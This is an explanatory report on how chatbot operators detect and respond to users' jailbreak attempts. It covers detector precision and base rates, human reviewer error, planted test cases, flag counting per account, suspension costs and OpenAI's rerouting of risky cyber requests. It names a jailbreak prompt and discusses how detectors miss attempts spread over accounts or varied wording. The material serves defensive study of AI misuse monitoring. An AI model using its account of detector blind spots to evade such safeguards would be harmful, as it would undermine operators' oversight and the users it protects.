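Banks have tried to shorten the queue with a second model that scores the alerts. Eddin, Bono and colleagues tested one in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), using about half a million transfers that a bank's fixed rules had flagged. Fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts were suspicious. The model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept over 90% of the true ones, which is about as good as the running example's second test with shared errors. If 30 of 1,000 flagged accounts were suspicious, the model would leave 27 of them in the queue,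 along with 194 false alerts. Analysts would have 78% fewer alerts to read, but only 12% of the remaining alerts would be true.

The labels in that study record whether the bank reported a transfer, so the model learned to predict the bank's decisions rather than actual laundering. Late labels also reduced its performance. Adding information about an account's links to known suspicious accounts raised recall by 13.4 percentage points when labels were available immediately, but by at most 6.4 points when they arrived a week late.

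Reviewing fewer alerts can mean missing more cases. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% and caught 80% of suspicious cases. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) tried using a model's scores to close the lowest-scoring alerts automatically, with a dedicated team checking the closed ones. It also tried letting capacity planners use the scores to decide which alerts investigators should read first.

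### The claim that 95% of alerts are false

Writers on money laundering often claim that 95% of alerts are false, or give a similar figure, and usually cite someone else for it:

| Publication | Share of alerts said to be false | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Furst | 90–95% | PwC |
| Columbia SIPA | 90–95% | a footnote |
| FF News | more than 90% | McKinsey, by way of a software vendor |
| The Stack | over 95% | Global Investigations Review, for the cost of investigating them |
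| Eddin and colleagues | 95–98% | Lannoo and Parlour |
| Jensen and Iosifidis | can be over 98% | an earlier publication |

The oldest of these is Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (2017), a guest post on a software company's blog. The others include Columbia SIPA's white paper *Detecting Financial Crimes* and articles by FF News and The Stack. Following these citations turned up no alert count with a stated sample and period.

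The claim is still plausible. In the 2017 bank survey, about 96% of alerts didn't lead to a report, and over 97% of the flagged accounts in Eddin and colleagues' data weren't suspicious. But a bank can dismiss a real case of laundering, so neither figure is exactly the share of false alarms.

The industry often calls this share the "false-positive rate", a confusion that Erbacher also found in security research.

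### Setting the threshold from the number of reviewers

An operator can choose a threshold that produces only as many flags as its staff can read. If a service has N conversations a day and its reviewers can read k flags a day, the flag rate can't exceed k / N. For nine reviewers on the imaginary service, that limit is 1,080 in a million, or 0.108%. The operator can score a week of traffic and pick the threshold that 0.108% of conversations reach. It needs labelled attempts only to measure the lost recall.

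The next table uses invented rates for the running example's detector at higher thresholds, without a second test.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Flags a day | Precision | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 91 |
| 0.2% | 75% | 2,748 | 27% | 23 |
| 0.04% | 60% | 1,000 | 60% | 9 |
| 0.01% | 45% | 550 | 82% | 5 |

With nine reviewers, raising the threshold gives 60% recall, while adding the good second test gives 81%. A second test that shares errors with the first also gives 81% recall, but it needs 24 reviewers. Raising the threshold instead gives 75% recall with 23 reviewers.

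Raising the threshold so that the queue needs nine reviewers instead of 91 removes 9,890 flags a day, including 300 jailbreak attempts. Reviewers who read those flags would find one attempt in every 33 flags, or one for every 100 minutes of reading. Whether it is worth paying the 82 extra reviewers depends on how much harm the operator can prevent by finding an attempt.

A fixed threshold and a fixed daily number of flags have different effects when traffic changes. If attempts double because users are copying a new prompt, a fixed threshold makes the queue longer, so reviewers notice. A fixed number keeps the queue the same length, and the new attempts may push out lower-scoring attempts. An operator that fixes the number should therefore track the lowest score in the queue, which will rise when more conversations get high scores.

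### Reading some conversations that nobody flagged

Reviewers also need time to audit unflagged conversations. Retraining the detector on their verdicts about flagged conversations can't replace these audits, because those verdicts don't cover the attempts the detector missed. Banks eventually learn from their customers which unflagged card payments were fraudulent, but a chatbot service has to use some of its reviewers' time to label unflagged conversations.

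In the running example, the 24 reviewers have time for 72 more conversations a day. The detector flagged 8,082 conversations that the second test then cleared, and 90 of those are attempts. If the reviewers read 72 of these a day, they would find about four attempts every five days. If they instead read 72 a day chosen at random from the conversations the detector didn't flag, they would find a missed attempt about once every 137 days.

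The cleared conversations are therefore the best place to look for the second test's mistakes, and the bank that closed alerts automatically had a team to check the closed alerts for mistakes. But some of the 72 should still come from a random sample of unflagged conversations, in case the detector never flags a certain kind of attempt.

### Whether to accept more false alarms

Some security researchers would rather have too many alerts than miss an attack. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained models to recognise malicious commands that misuse programs built into Windows. In tests, the models averaged 99.8% precision and 99.0% recall. In a simulation, they detected all 83 malicious commands, some of which came from the training data, while Windows Defender detected eight.

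Stamp then ran the models on live commands from many computers and got far more false alarms than expected, though the paper doesn't say how many. Stamp attributes the excess to the base-rate fallacy and recommends filtering the results before they reach analysts, because too many false alarms would hide real attacks. But the paper also argues that it is better for analysts to sift through more false alarms than to risk missing malicious activity.

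Lowering the threshold helps only if there are enough reviewers to read the extra flags. Suppose the imaginary service has 91 reviewers and no second test, and it lowers its threshold, which gives 97% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It gets 50,920 flags a day, but its reviewers can read only 10,920. If they choose at random, they will read about 208 attempts a day, compared with 900 at the original threshold. If they start with the highest scores, they will read almost the same conversations as they did at the original threshold.

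False alarms may also make people read less carefully, which security teams call alert fatigue. There is little direct evidence from people who review security alerts or chat logs. Axelsson relied on studies of industrial operators, and Stamp cites no measurements of analysts' attention. The evidence is much better on the related question of how often people overlook something they rarely see.

### How well people find rare targets

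*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a simulated baggage-screening task that Wolfe and colleagues ran in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images.

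Experts also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session.

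| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | Healthy mammograms reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Single session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in misses is unlikely to be. All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one found each of the other eight. The radiologists knew the single session was an experiment, so prevalence wasn't the only difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real.

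*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but they were about as good at telling targets from other things as when targets were common. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. The size of the effect is less certain, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of possible publication bias. Few studies used a prevalence below 1%.

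Not every experiment finds more misses when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. The causes of the misses aren't settled. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

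The prevalence a reviewer faces is the share of queued conversations that are attempts, which is the precision of the flags. A good second test raises this share from 8.3% to 80%, so it may help reviewers notice attempts as well as reduce their workload. Only about one in 9,900 unflagged conversations is an attempt, so reviewers are most likely to overlook attempts in a random sample of those conversations.

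These experiments all used images, and reading a conversation for three minutes is a different task. Caruso and colleagues also describe studies in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people put more borderline items in it. Deciding whether a conversation is a jailbreak attempt may be more like this sorting than like finding a gun in a suitcase. If so, reviewers who see few attempts could start counting rude or odd conversations as attempts.

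### Precision after human review

A reviewer is another imperfect test, so a confirmation multiplies the odds that a conversation is a real attempt by the reviewer's likelihood ratio. The next table compares two hypothetical teams. The careful team confirms 90% of attempts and wrongly confirms 5% of innocent conversations. The reluctant team confirms 70% of attempts, missing 30% like the radiologists in their normal work, and wrongly confirms 3% of innocent conversations.

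| Queue | Precision before review | After the careful team | After the reluctant team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 8.3% | 62% (810 true, 500 false) | 68% (630 true, 300 false) |
| Second test with shared errors | 29% | 88% (729 true, 100 false) | 90% (567 true, 60 false) |
| Good second test | 80% | 99% (729 true, 10 false) | 99% (567 true, 6 false) |

With the detector alone, the careful team would still wrongly confirm 500 innocent conversations a day. The reluctant team has slightly higher precision in the first two rows, but it finds 162 to 180 fewer attempts a day. An operator that judged its reviewers by precision alone would prefer the reluctant team.

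Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the detectors. When the second test shares errors with the first, most of the false flags that remain are likely to be hard negatives, such as questions about security. If the careful team wrongly confirmed 20% of these false flags instead of 5%, its precision would drop from 88% to 65%.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an Australian service where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. A chatbot service could save time by giving a second reviewer only the conversations that the first one confirmed. With the detector alone and the careful team, this would take 11 more reviewers. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, wrong confirmations would fall from 500 to 25 a day, but correct ones would also fall, from 810 to 729. The errors are probably not independent, though.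 Chen and Howe cite earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which two people searching the same images tended to miss the same targets.

### Planting known cases in the queue

To measure reviewers' error rates, an operator can plant conversations whose correct labels it already knows. Many countries require similar tests at airports. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those who do poorly over a month have to take extra training.

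Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method as a routine check. They gave the planted mammograms fictitious names and medical records, and made sure none led to an official diagnosis. A chatbot service would likewise have to keep planted conversations from triggering warnings to users or entering its prevalence estimates.

Suppose 2% of the conversations that each reviewer reads are planted, and half of those are attempts. In 20 working days, a reviewer would see about 24 planted attempts. If the reviewer's true recall is 90%, an estimate of it from those attempts would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. For a team of 24, the margin would be about 2.5 points. A month of planted cases can therefore measure the team's recall fairly well, but each individual's only roughly. The planted innocent conversations should include hard negatives, since an easy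 set would make reviewers' false-positive rate look too low.

Planted cases may also help reviewers notice real ones, but mainly when the two are similar. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for two rare letters, and the planted trials contained one of them four times as often as the other. Detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Planting many role-play prompts might therefore make reviewers better at spotting them but not translated requests.

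Planting many cases can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe gave each person half as many ordinary images as under double reading and added enough planted targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe didn't recommend a clinical trial. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier reduced misses with short bursts of frequent targets, but this also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe note that the effect wears off within a few dozen images.

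Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every image whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them that targets were rare. Giving reviewers feedback only on planted attempts avoids that problem and still shows them what they missed.

### The privacy cost of review

For each false flag in the queue, a stranger reads an innocent user's conversation. With the detector alone, reviewers would read 9,990 innocent conversations a day, or about 3.6 million a year. Adding the good second test would cut this to about 200 a day, or 73,000 a year.

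False flags fall more heavily on some users than on others. In the earlier example of shared errors, the detector flagged 30% of innocent conversations about security or violent fiction, and the second test kept 60% of those flags. A crime novelist with 250 such conversations a year could expect reviewers to read about 45 of them. If false flags were spread evenly, a user with 250 innocent conversations a year would have a 92% chance that a reviewer read at least one of them with the detector alone, and a 5% chance after the good second test.

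Audits add to the number of innocent conversations that reviewers read, because nearly everything in a random sample is innocent. Reading 72 conversations a day comes to about 26,000 a year, all from users who did nothing to trigger a flag.

An operator can hide names and account details from reviewers and show them only the flagged messages at first. But having less context makes innocent conversations harder to recognise, so reviewers should be able to ask for the rest before they confirm a flag.

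## Weighing repeated flags on one account

A reviewer often can't tell from one flagged conversation what the user was trying to do, but the rest of the account may help. People who try to jailbreak a chatbot tend to try more than once. In the WildChat logs, the 211 users who pasted in the "Narotica" prompt did so more than 18 times each on average. Warnings and suspensions also apply to whole accounts, so an operator has to judge the account before using them.

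Microsoft scores each customer's pattern of use on Azure OpenAI, a service through which businesses use OpenAI's models. The score depends on how often Microsoft's classifiers find harmful content and how severe that content is. Recurring jailbreak attempts raise the score because Microsoft treats them as a sign of intent. Microsoft's *Abuse Monitoring* describes a simpler rule for a healthcare chatbot service. A user who sends several problematic prompts in a short period loses access to AI-generated answers, though the business running the chatbot can restore it.

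Counting flags by account gives the detector more chances to catch someone who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but it also lets false flags add up against an innocent user.

### False flags on heavy users

Take a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and an innocent user who has 1,000 conversations a year. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.999^1000, or 36.8%. The other 63% of such users get at least one false flag. The chance of exactly k false flags in n conversations is

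P(k) = C(n, k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of n. This gives 36.8% for one flag and 18.4% for two. Together with the 36.8% who get none, that makes 92%, so 8% of these users get three or more.

| Innocent conversations a year | Users with at least one false flag | Users with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0% |
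| 3,000 | 95% | 58% |

Suspending accounts after three flags in a year would affect about one in 6,700 of the lightest users and more than half of the heaviest, although all of them are innocent.

The running example's detector has a 1% false-positive rate, so a user who has 1,000 innocent conversations a year would get ten false flags on average, and 99.7% of such users would get at least three. The operator would have to add a second test or raise the threshold before counting flags by account.

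### Catching persistent users with a strict detector

A higher threshold lowers recall, but a persistent user gives the detector several chances. Suppose the detector has only 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and the operator acts on any account with two or more flags in a year. Someone who makes ten attempts in that year escapes only if the detector flags none or one of them. The chance of none is 0.5^10, or 1/1,024, and the chance of exactly one is 10/1,024. The rule catches the other 1,013 of every 1,024 such users, or 98.9%.

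For an innocent user with 1,000 conversations, the chance of no false flags is 0.9999^1000, or 90.48%, and the chance of exactly one is 9.05%. That leaves a 0.47% chance of two or more.

The rule's precision depends on the share of accounts that belong to people who make attempts. On the imaginary service, one conversation in 1,000 is an attempt, so if every account has 1,000 conversations a year, accounts average one attempt a year. If all of these attempts came from people who try ten times a year, those people would hold 10% of the accounts, whereas only 0.1% of conversations are attempts. For a rarer kind of attempt, such as one seeking help with weapons, the share of accounts might be 0.1% or less.

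| Flags required | Ten-attempt users caught | Innocent users caught | Precision if 10% of accounts make ten attempts | Precision if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 9.5% | 54% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 0.47% | 96% | 17% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 0.015% | 99.9% | 86% |

Someone who tries only once has a 50% chance of getting a flag, but a two-flag rule will almost never catch that person.

The 98.9% figure also depends on each attempt having an independent chance of being caught. If half of the ten-attempt users stick to a method that the detector always catches and the other half to one that it always misses, average recall is still 50%, but a two-flag rule catches only 50% of the users. Even when users vary their wording, the rule catches only 26% of them if their method has 10% recall per attempt.

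### When the same mistake repeats

False flags on one account aren't independent. A crime novelist, a security researcher or a content moderator may have the same kind of conversation every working day, and a detector that wrongly flags one of these conversations will probably flag many of them.

Suppose the strict detector's false flags all fall on 1% of innocent users, and it flags 1% of those users' conversations. Its overall false-positive rate is still 0.01%, but a rule based on the number of flags per account now works very differently.

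| Flags required | Innocent users caught, errors spread evenly | Innocent users caught, errors concentrated on 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.47% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 1.0% |
| 10 | almost none | 0.5% |

A three-flag rule catches about 65 times as many innocent users as it would if false alarms were spread evenly across accounts. If 0.1% of accounts make ten jailbreak attempts each, the rule's precision is 9% instead of 86%. Requiring ten flags would still catch about half of the novelists and researchers, but only one in 1,024 of the people who make ten attempts.

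The likelihood ratio of a new flag depends on the account's earlier flags. If a novelist's account already has nine flags on scenes from a thriller, a tenth is likely whether or not the novelist has ever tried to jailbreak the chatbot. The tenth flag's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and it adds almost no evidence of a jailbreak attempt.

The LMSYS logs contain errors of this type. Zeng and colleagues checked the phrases they had listed to find aggressive demands, and only 16.5% of the flags were right, partly because the phrases also matched classification tasks that asked for a "yes or no" answer. A moderator who used one such prompt to sort 500 comments could get 500 false flags from a single mistake. Across the English logs, 37.4% of flagged messages exactly repeated an earlier flagged message, but that figure includes different people copying the same jailbreak prompt, so it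 doesn't show how often one user's flags repeat.

Repeated false flags could also affect an innocent user's chance to appeal. Microsoft usually lets customers explain or correct abusive behaviour before it suspends them, but makes an exception for severe or recurring abuse. A second review, automated or human, precedes that decision. If this review repeats the detector's mistake, an innocent customer with many false flags will look like a recurring abuser.

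### Better ways to count

Three flags in 50 conversations are much stronger evidence than three in 3,000, so dividing flags by conversations removes some of the bias against heavy users. But a new user with one false flag in three conversations has a rate of 33%, and someone making attempts can lower their rate by adding harmless conversations. Microsoft offers its Azure customers a dashboard that shows the number and share of abusive requests for each user, an abuse score between 0 and 1, and the score's recent trend. Microsoft advises customers to check other signals before restricting anyone.

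The operator could also make the required count depend on the number of conversations. If 0.1% of innocent conversations are wrongly flagged, then to catch fewer than 0.1% of innocent users the operator would need three flags from someone with 100 conversations, six from someone with 1,000 and eleven from someone with 3,000. This treats heavy users more fairly, but it assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't protect the novelist.

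Old flags should also expire, because otherwise every active user would eventually reach any fixed count. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, an innocent user who has 1,000 conversations a year has an 8% chance of reaching three flags in that year. If the operator restarts the count each month, the chance of reaching three flags in at least one month of the year is about 0.1%. A user who made ten attempts in an afternoon would still stand out under a monthly count, but a user who made one attempt a month would not.

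Counting distinct kinds of evidence deals more directly with repeated errors. Five flags on the same pasted paragraph could count as one piece of evidence, while an account that used a known jailbreak prompt and then resent the refused request in another language would have two. Flags should count separately only if they have different causes, since two detectors can make the same mistake about one conversation.

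Flags can also carry different weights. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), a study of when to respond to a suspected network intrusion, the learned policies usually intervened after more than 130 alerts. Severe alerts had the most influence, followed by warnings and then login attempts. That threshold is specific to the network and attackers in the study, so a chatbot operator would have to set its own using labelled accounts.

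The operator can also compare users with others who do similar work. Ten flags in 1,000 conversations would be extraordinary for a user expected to get 0.1, but average for a thriller writer if the detector flags 1% of thriller writers' conversations. In that group, 25 flags would be unusual, since fewer than one innocent writer in 10,000 would get that many by chance. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on disloyal employees that used profiles of both individuals and roles to find abnormal behaviour. A chatbot operator rarely knows its users' jobs and would have to infer them from conversations, which is intrusive. Anyone who posed convincingly as a novelist could also get more flags before seeming unusual.

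### Waiting before acting on an alarm

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (*INFORMS Journal on Computing*, 2008) proposes "waiting-time" policies as a middle course between acting on every alarm, when most are false, and ignoring them all. Under these policies, an operator waits a specified time after an alarm to see whether more follow before acting.

*The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) calculates the best waiting time with dynamic programming, which accounts for how today's decision affects later ones. Because the result is hard to apply in many situations, the paper also develops a simpler "myopic" policy, which minimises expected cost in the current period only. In simulations, the myopic waiting policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than both a "Bayes" policy and "m-strike" policies, which act after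 a fixed number of alarms.

The value of waiting for a second flag depends on how much harm a guilty user can do in the meantime and how many innocent users the delay spares. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts with 1,000 conversations each a year, and 1,000 of those accounts make ten jailbreak attempts each. With the strict detector and independent errors, the service would suspend 999 guilty users and about 95,000 innocent ones if it acted on the first flag. If it waited for a second flag, it would suspend 989 guilty users and about 4,700 innocent ones.

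The delay spares about 90,000 innocent users and allows about 2,000 more attempts. Acting at once would be better only if an average attempt did more harm than about 45 wrongful suspensions. That seems unlikely for a request to write something rude, but possible for a request about a biological weapon.

If the same false flags are concentrated on 1% of users, waiting for a second flag spares almost none of them, because nearly all of them will get one. The operator would learn more by having someone read the first few flagged conversations.

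Mehrani and colleagues study a similar choice for employees who may be misusing their access to a company's systems. The company plants decoy files or controls that nobody needs for normal work and records who interacts with them. In their mathematical model, the company acts after one, two or three interactions within a fixed period. The model allows a return to the same decoy to have a different probability from a visit to a new one. Waiting for more than one interaction can reduce total losses, but acting on the first can be better when a malicious employee would do much more damage than a false accusation.

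They also found that a higher count can lose its advantage once the company adjusts the rest of the system to catch as many malicious employees as before. The same can happen with chatbot flags. At one of the thresholds invented for the running example, the detector has 60% recall and a 0.04% false-positive rate. Requiring three flags at that threshold would catch 98.8% of ten-attempt users, almost the same share as requiring two from the strict detector, but it would also catch 0.8% of innocent users instead of 0.5%.

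The operator therefore has to choose the threshold and the number of flags together. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies* reports that adjusting the detector's settings reduced costs significantly compared with waiting at fixed settings. For a chatbot, this could mean lowering the threshold for an account that already has a flag and having people read whatever the more sensitive detector finds.

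*A Network Security Classification Game* compares a defender who must fix the number of observations in advance with one who can decide after each observation whether to continue. When the number is fixed, the defender's best rule is to compare the count of a certain type of attack with a threshold. The second approach is useful for a chatbot operator, who can keep observing an account with one flag and immediately send an account with several different flags to a reviewer.

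### Attempts spread over many accounts

All of these rules assume one account per person. If someone makes ten attempts, each from a different account, each account gets at most one true flag, so a two-flag rule will probably catch none of them. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, acknowledge that totals by user ID miss activity split across accounts, and suggest linking accounts through details that are harder to vary, such as payment methods or devices.

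Such links can also group innocent people together. If 50 colleagues share an internet address and each has 1,000 conversations a year, a detector with a false-positive rate of only 0.01% will produce an average of five false flags a year for that address. A two-flag rule would flag 96% of such offices. The same problem arises when a business account carries messages from thousands of its own customers, which is why Microsoft's dashboard needs a separate identifier for each user.

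An account that stays below the limit may still have been used for jailbreak attempts. Its owner may have tried only once, used a method the detector doesn't recognise or moved to another account.

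## Choosing a response that the evidence can support

An operator that knows how likely a flagged conversation is to be a real jailbreak attempt still has to decide what to do about the user. An 8% chance may be enough to justify keeping a copy of the conversation, but closing the account may require more than a 90% chance. The decision depends on how much harm the operator would do by acting against an innocent user and how much it would allow by ignoring a guilty one.

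### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a flagged conversation is an attempt, W the cost of acting against an innocent user and M the cost of doing nothing about a real attempt. If the operator acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × W, because it does harm only when the user is innocent. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × W < p × M

which rearranges to

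p > W / (W + M)

Only the ratio of the two harms, W / M, matters, so M can be set to 1. If a wrongful ban is 50 times as bad as a missed attempt, a ban requires the probability of an attempt to be above 50/51, or about 98%. If a wrongful warning is a fifth as bad as a missed attempt, a warning requires a probability above 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. Equivalently, the odds of an attempt must be above W / M, which is 50 to 1 for the ban and 1 to 5 for the warning.

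In the running example, only 8.3% of the detector's flags are correct, which is too few to justify even a warning. Warning all 10,890 flagged users would deal with 900 real attempts, but the 9,990 wrongful warnings would do as much harm as 1,998 missed attempts. After the good second test, 80% of flags are correct. Warning the 1,010 users still flagged would deal with 810 attempts, and the 200 wrongful warnings would do only as much harm as 40 missed ones. Banning these users instead would mean 200 wrongful bans, which would do as much harm as 10,000 missed attempts.

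Human review can raise the probability that a flagged conversation is a real attempt enough to support a ban, but barely. If the careful team of reviewers checks the conversations still flagged after the good second test, it confirms 729 real attempts and 10 innocent conversations, so 98.6% of its confirmations are correct. If the remaining false flags are mostly hard negatives and the team wrongly confirms 20% of them instead of 5%, that share falls to 95%, which is too low for a ban.

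Nobody can measure exactly how bad a wrongful ban or a missed attempt is, but an operator can work out what its current policy assumes about them. Banning users when 80% of flags are right makes sense only if a wrongful ban is at most four times as bad as a missed attempt. If the operator thinks a wrongful ban is worse than that, flags of this accuracy don't justify banning users.

The formula also assumes that the response prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share e, the operator should replace M with e × M:

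p > W / (W + e × M)

If a warning deters only one guilty user in five, it requires a 50% probability that the user is guilty, instead of 17%. If half of banned users open another account, a ban requires a probability of 99%.

A milder response may also have prevented most of the harm already. Suppose a refusal prevents 80% of it and a wrongful refusal causes a loss of 0.5. A ban could then prevent only the remaining 20%, and would cause an extra loss of 49.5 for each innocent user. It would be better than the refusal only if the probability of an attempt exceeded 49.5/49.7, or 99.6%.

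### An attempt isn't proof of harmful intent

People try to jailbreak chatbots out of curiosity, for fun or to test them. About a quarter of the chatbot users in the survey of roughly 900 people said they had tried it, and presumably few of them were planning anything dangerous.

Suppose one in 100 of the people who attempt a jailbreak means to do serious harm. A perfect detector, with 100% recall and no false alarms, would flag all 1,000 daily attempts on the imaginary service, but only ten would come from people who mean serious harm. The detector's precision would be 100% for attempts and 1% for serious harm, and no improvement in detecting attempts could raise the 1% figure.

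With a real detector, the two probabilities multiply:

P(serious harm | flag) = P(attempt | flag) × P(serious harm | attempt)

After the good second test, the share of flags that come from dangerous users is 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.8%. With the detector alone, it is 0.08%, or about nine dangerous users among 10,890 flags. Both figures assume that flagged attempts are as likely as other attempts to come from dangerous users, and they leave out dangerous users who don't attempt a jailbreak.

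An operator may still object to the attempt itself. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) includes attempts to get round safeguards among the uses that the company may prohibit. Refusing to reply or sending a warning can therefore be reasonable even if the user is harmless. But if the operator acts because it thinks the user is dangerous, it has to use the probability of danger in the cost rule.

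The wording of a request often doesn't reveal whether the user intends harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The person may want to repair the software or break into it. Someone with bad intentions may also not need a jailbreak, because the chatbot will answer an innocent-looking question. An operator that wants to find dangerous users therefore needs to label danger separately from jailbreak attempts, and needs evidence such as what the user asked for and whether they named a target.

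### Responses from mildest to gravest

The next table applies the cost rule to several responses. The costs are invented for this table, except those of the warning and the ban, and each response is assumed to prevent all the harm.

| Response | Cost if the user is innocent (missed attempt = 1) | Probability needed | Least evidence that is enough in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging the conversation for later study | 0.01 | 1% | the detector alone (8.3%) |
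| Warning | 0.2 | 17% | the good second test (80%) |
| Refusing one reply | 0.5 | 33% | the good second test |
| Using a weaker model for the rest of the day | 1 | 50% | the good second test |
| Suspending the account for a week | 10 | 91% | human review after the good second test (98.6%) |
| Permanent ban | 50 | 98% | human review after the good second test |

Logging does little harm by itself, and it lets the operator wait for further flags on the account. It still reduces the user's privacy, and more so the longer the operator keeps the conversation and the more people can read it. A warning may discourage someone who was only experimenting. But it may also frighten a novelist away from a legitimate subject, and it alerts a determined attacker that the operator has noticed.

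A refusal can stop the chatbot from giving a harmful answer, but a warning or ban the next day comes too late to do that. The operator has only seconds to decide whether to refuse, so it has to rely on automated tests instead of a human reviewer.

Refusals also make sense at much lower precision when a missed attempt could be catastrophic. If helping someone build a biological weapon is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a 1% chance that the request is a real attempt is enough to justify refusing. A weapons detector whose flags are right only 2% of the time could then be worth using for refusals, though not for bans.

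Overall precision can lead the operator to the wrong response for particular groups of flags. For example, the second test that shares errors with the detector keeps 1,800 false flags on conversations about security or violent fiction and 98 on all other subjects. If the 810 remaining attempts are divided equally between the two groups, precision is 18% for security and fiction and 81% for everything else. An operator that looked only at the overall precision of 30% would never refuse a reply. It would do better to refuse in the 81% group and treat security and fiction more leniently.

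### OpenAI's cyber checks

OpenAI began sending risky requests to a weaker model in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, this was the first model the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability. Automated detectors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks. If the older model could handle the task, a false alarm did less damage than a refusal would have, because the user still got an answer.

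OpenAI expected rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Most of the rerouted requests could still have been innocent, as is possible with any low flag rate. The company acknowledged that legitimate work might trigger the detectors and asked users to report mistakes.

Some of the checks applied to whole accounts, so a developer could lose the stronger model for other requests as well as the one that caused the flag. Individuals could regain access by verifying their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and companies could apply for a whole team. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on single requests.

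Identity verification makes false alarms less harmful, because it gives innocent users a way to regain access. Verified users may also make jailbreak attempts at a different rate. If their rate were ten times lower, a flag that is right 80% of the time for other users would be right only 29% of the time for them. But verifying someone's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do, and innocent users have to give up some privacy to correct the operator's mistake.

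OpenAI later compared access levels for GPT-5.5 using a request for code that exploits a published vulnerability. The default version flagged the chat, although OpenAI presents the request as a defensive task, checking a repair on a system the user is allowed to test. The evidence in the text is the same for every user, so the difference in treatment depends on who is asking.

Users didn't always know that OpenAI had rerouted them. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes how the model suddenly became slower and felt different to one paying subscriber on 12 February. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The rerouting later returned even though the subscriber had verified their identity. Other users blamed a bug for some of the wrong flags and said OpenAI had fixed it. One person's report doesn't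 show how many users were affected or how many flags were false.

At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program showed a notice when it had switched models, though the company promised notices elsewhere within days. Switching models without notice makes it harder for attackers to learn which wording triggers the detector. But innocent users can't report a mistake they don't know about, and they may spend hours trying to work out why their results have got worse.

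OpenAI has stricter rules for businesses whose software connects to its newer cyber models through an API. *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may temporarily cut off access when suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds. The business's software then receives an error message, and the business can ask OpenAI to restore access before a seven-day period ends. If the business has given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one person after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation.

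A collective suspension harms innocent people even when the flag is right. Suppose 200 people share access and one of them makes a jailbreak attempt. In the table, suspending one innocent person for a week counts as 10 times as bad as missing an attempt, so suspending the other 199 would be as bad as missing 1,990 attempts. The suspension could be justified only if the attempt were about 2,000 times as harmful as the average one.

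### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

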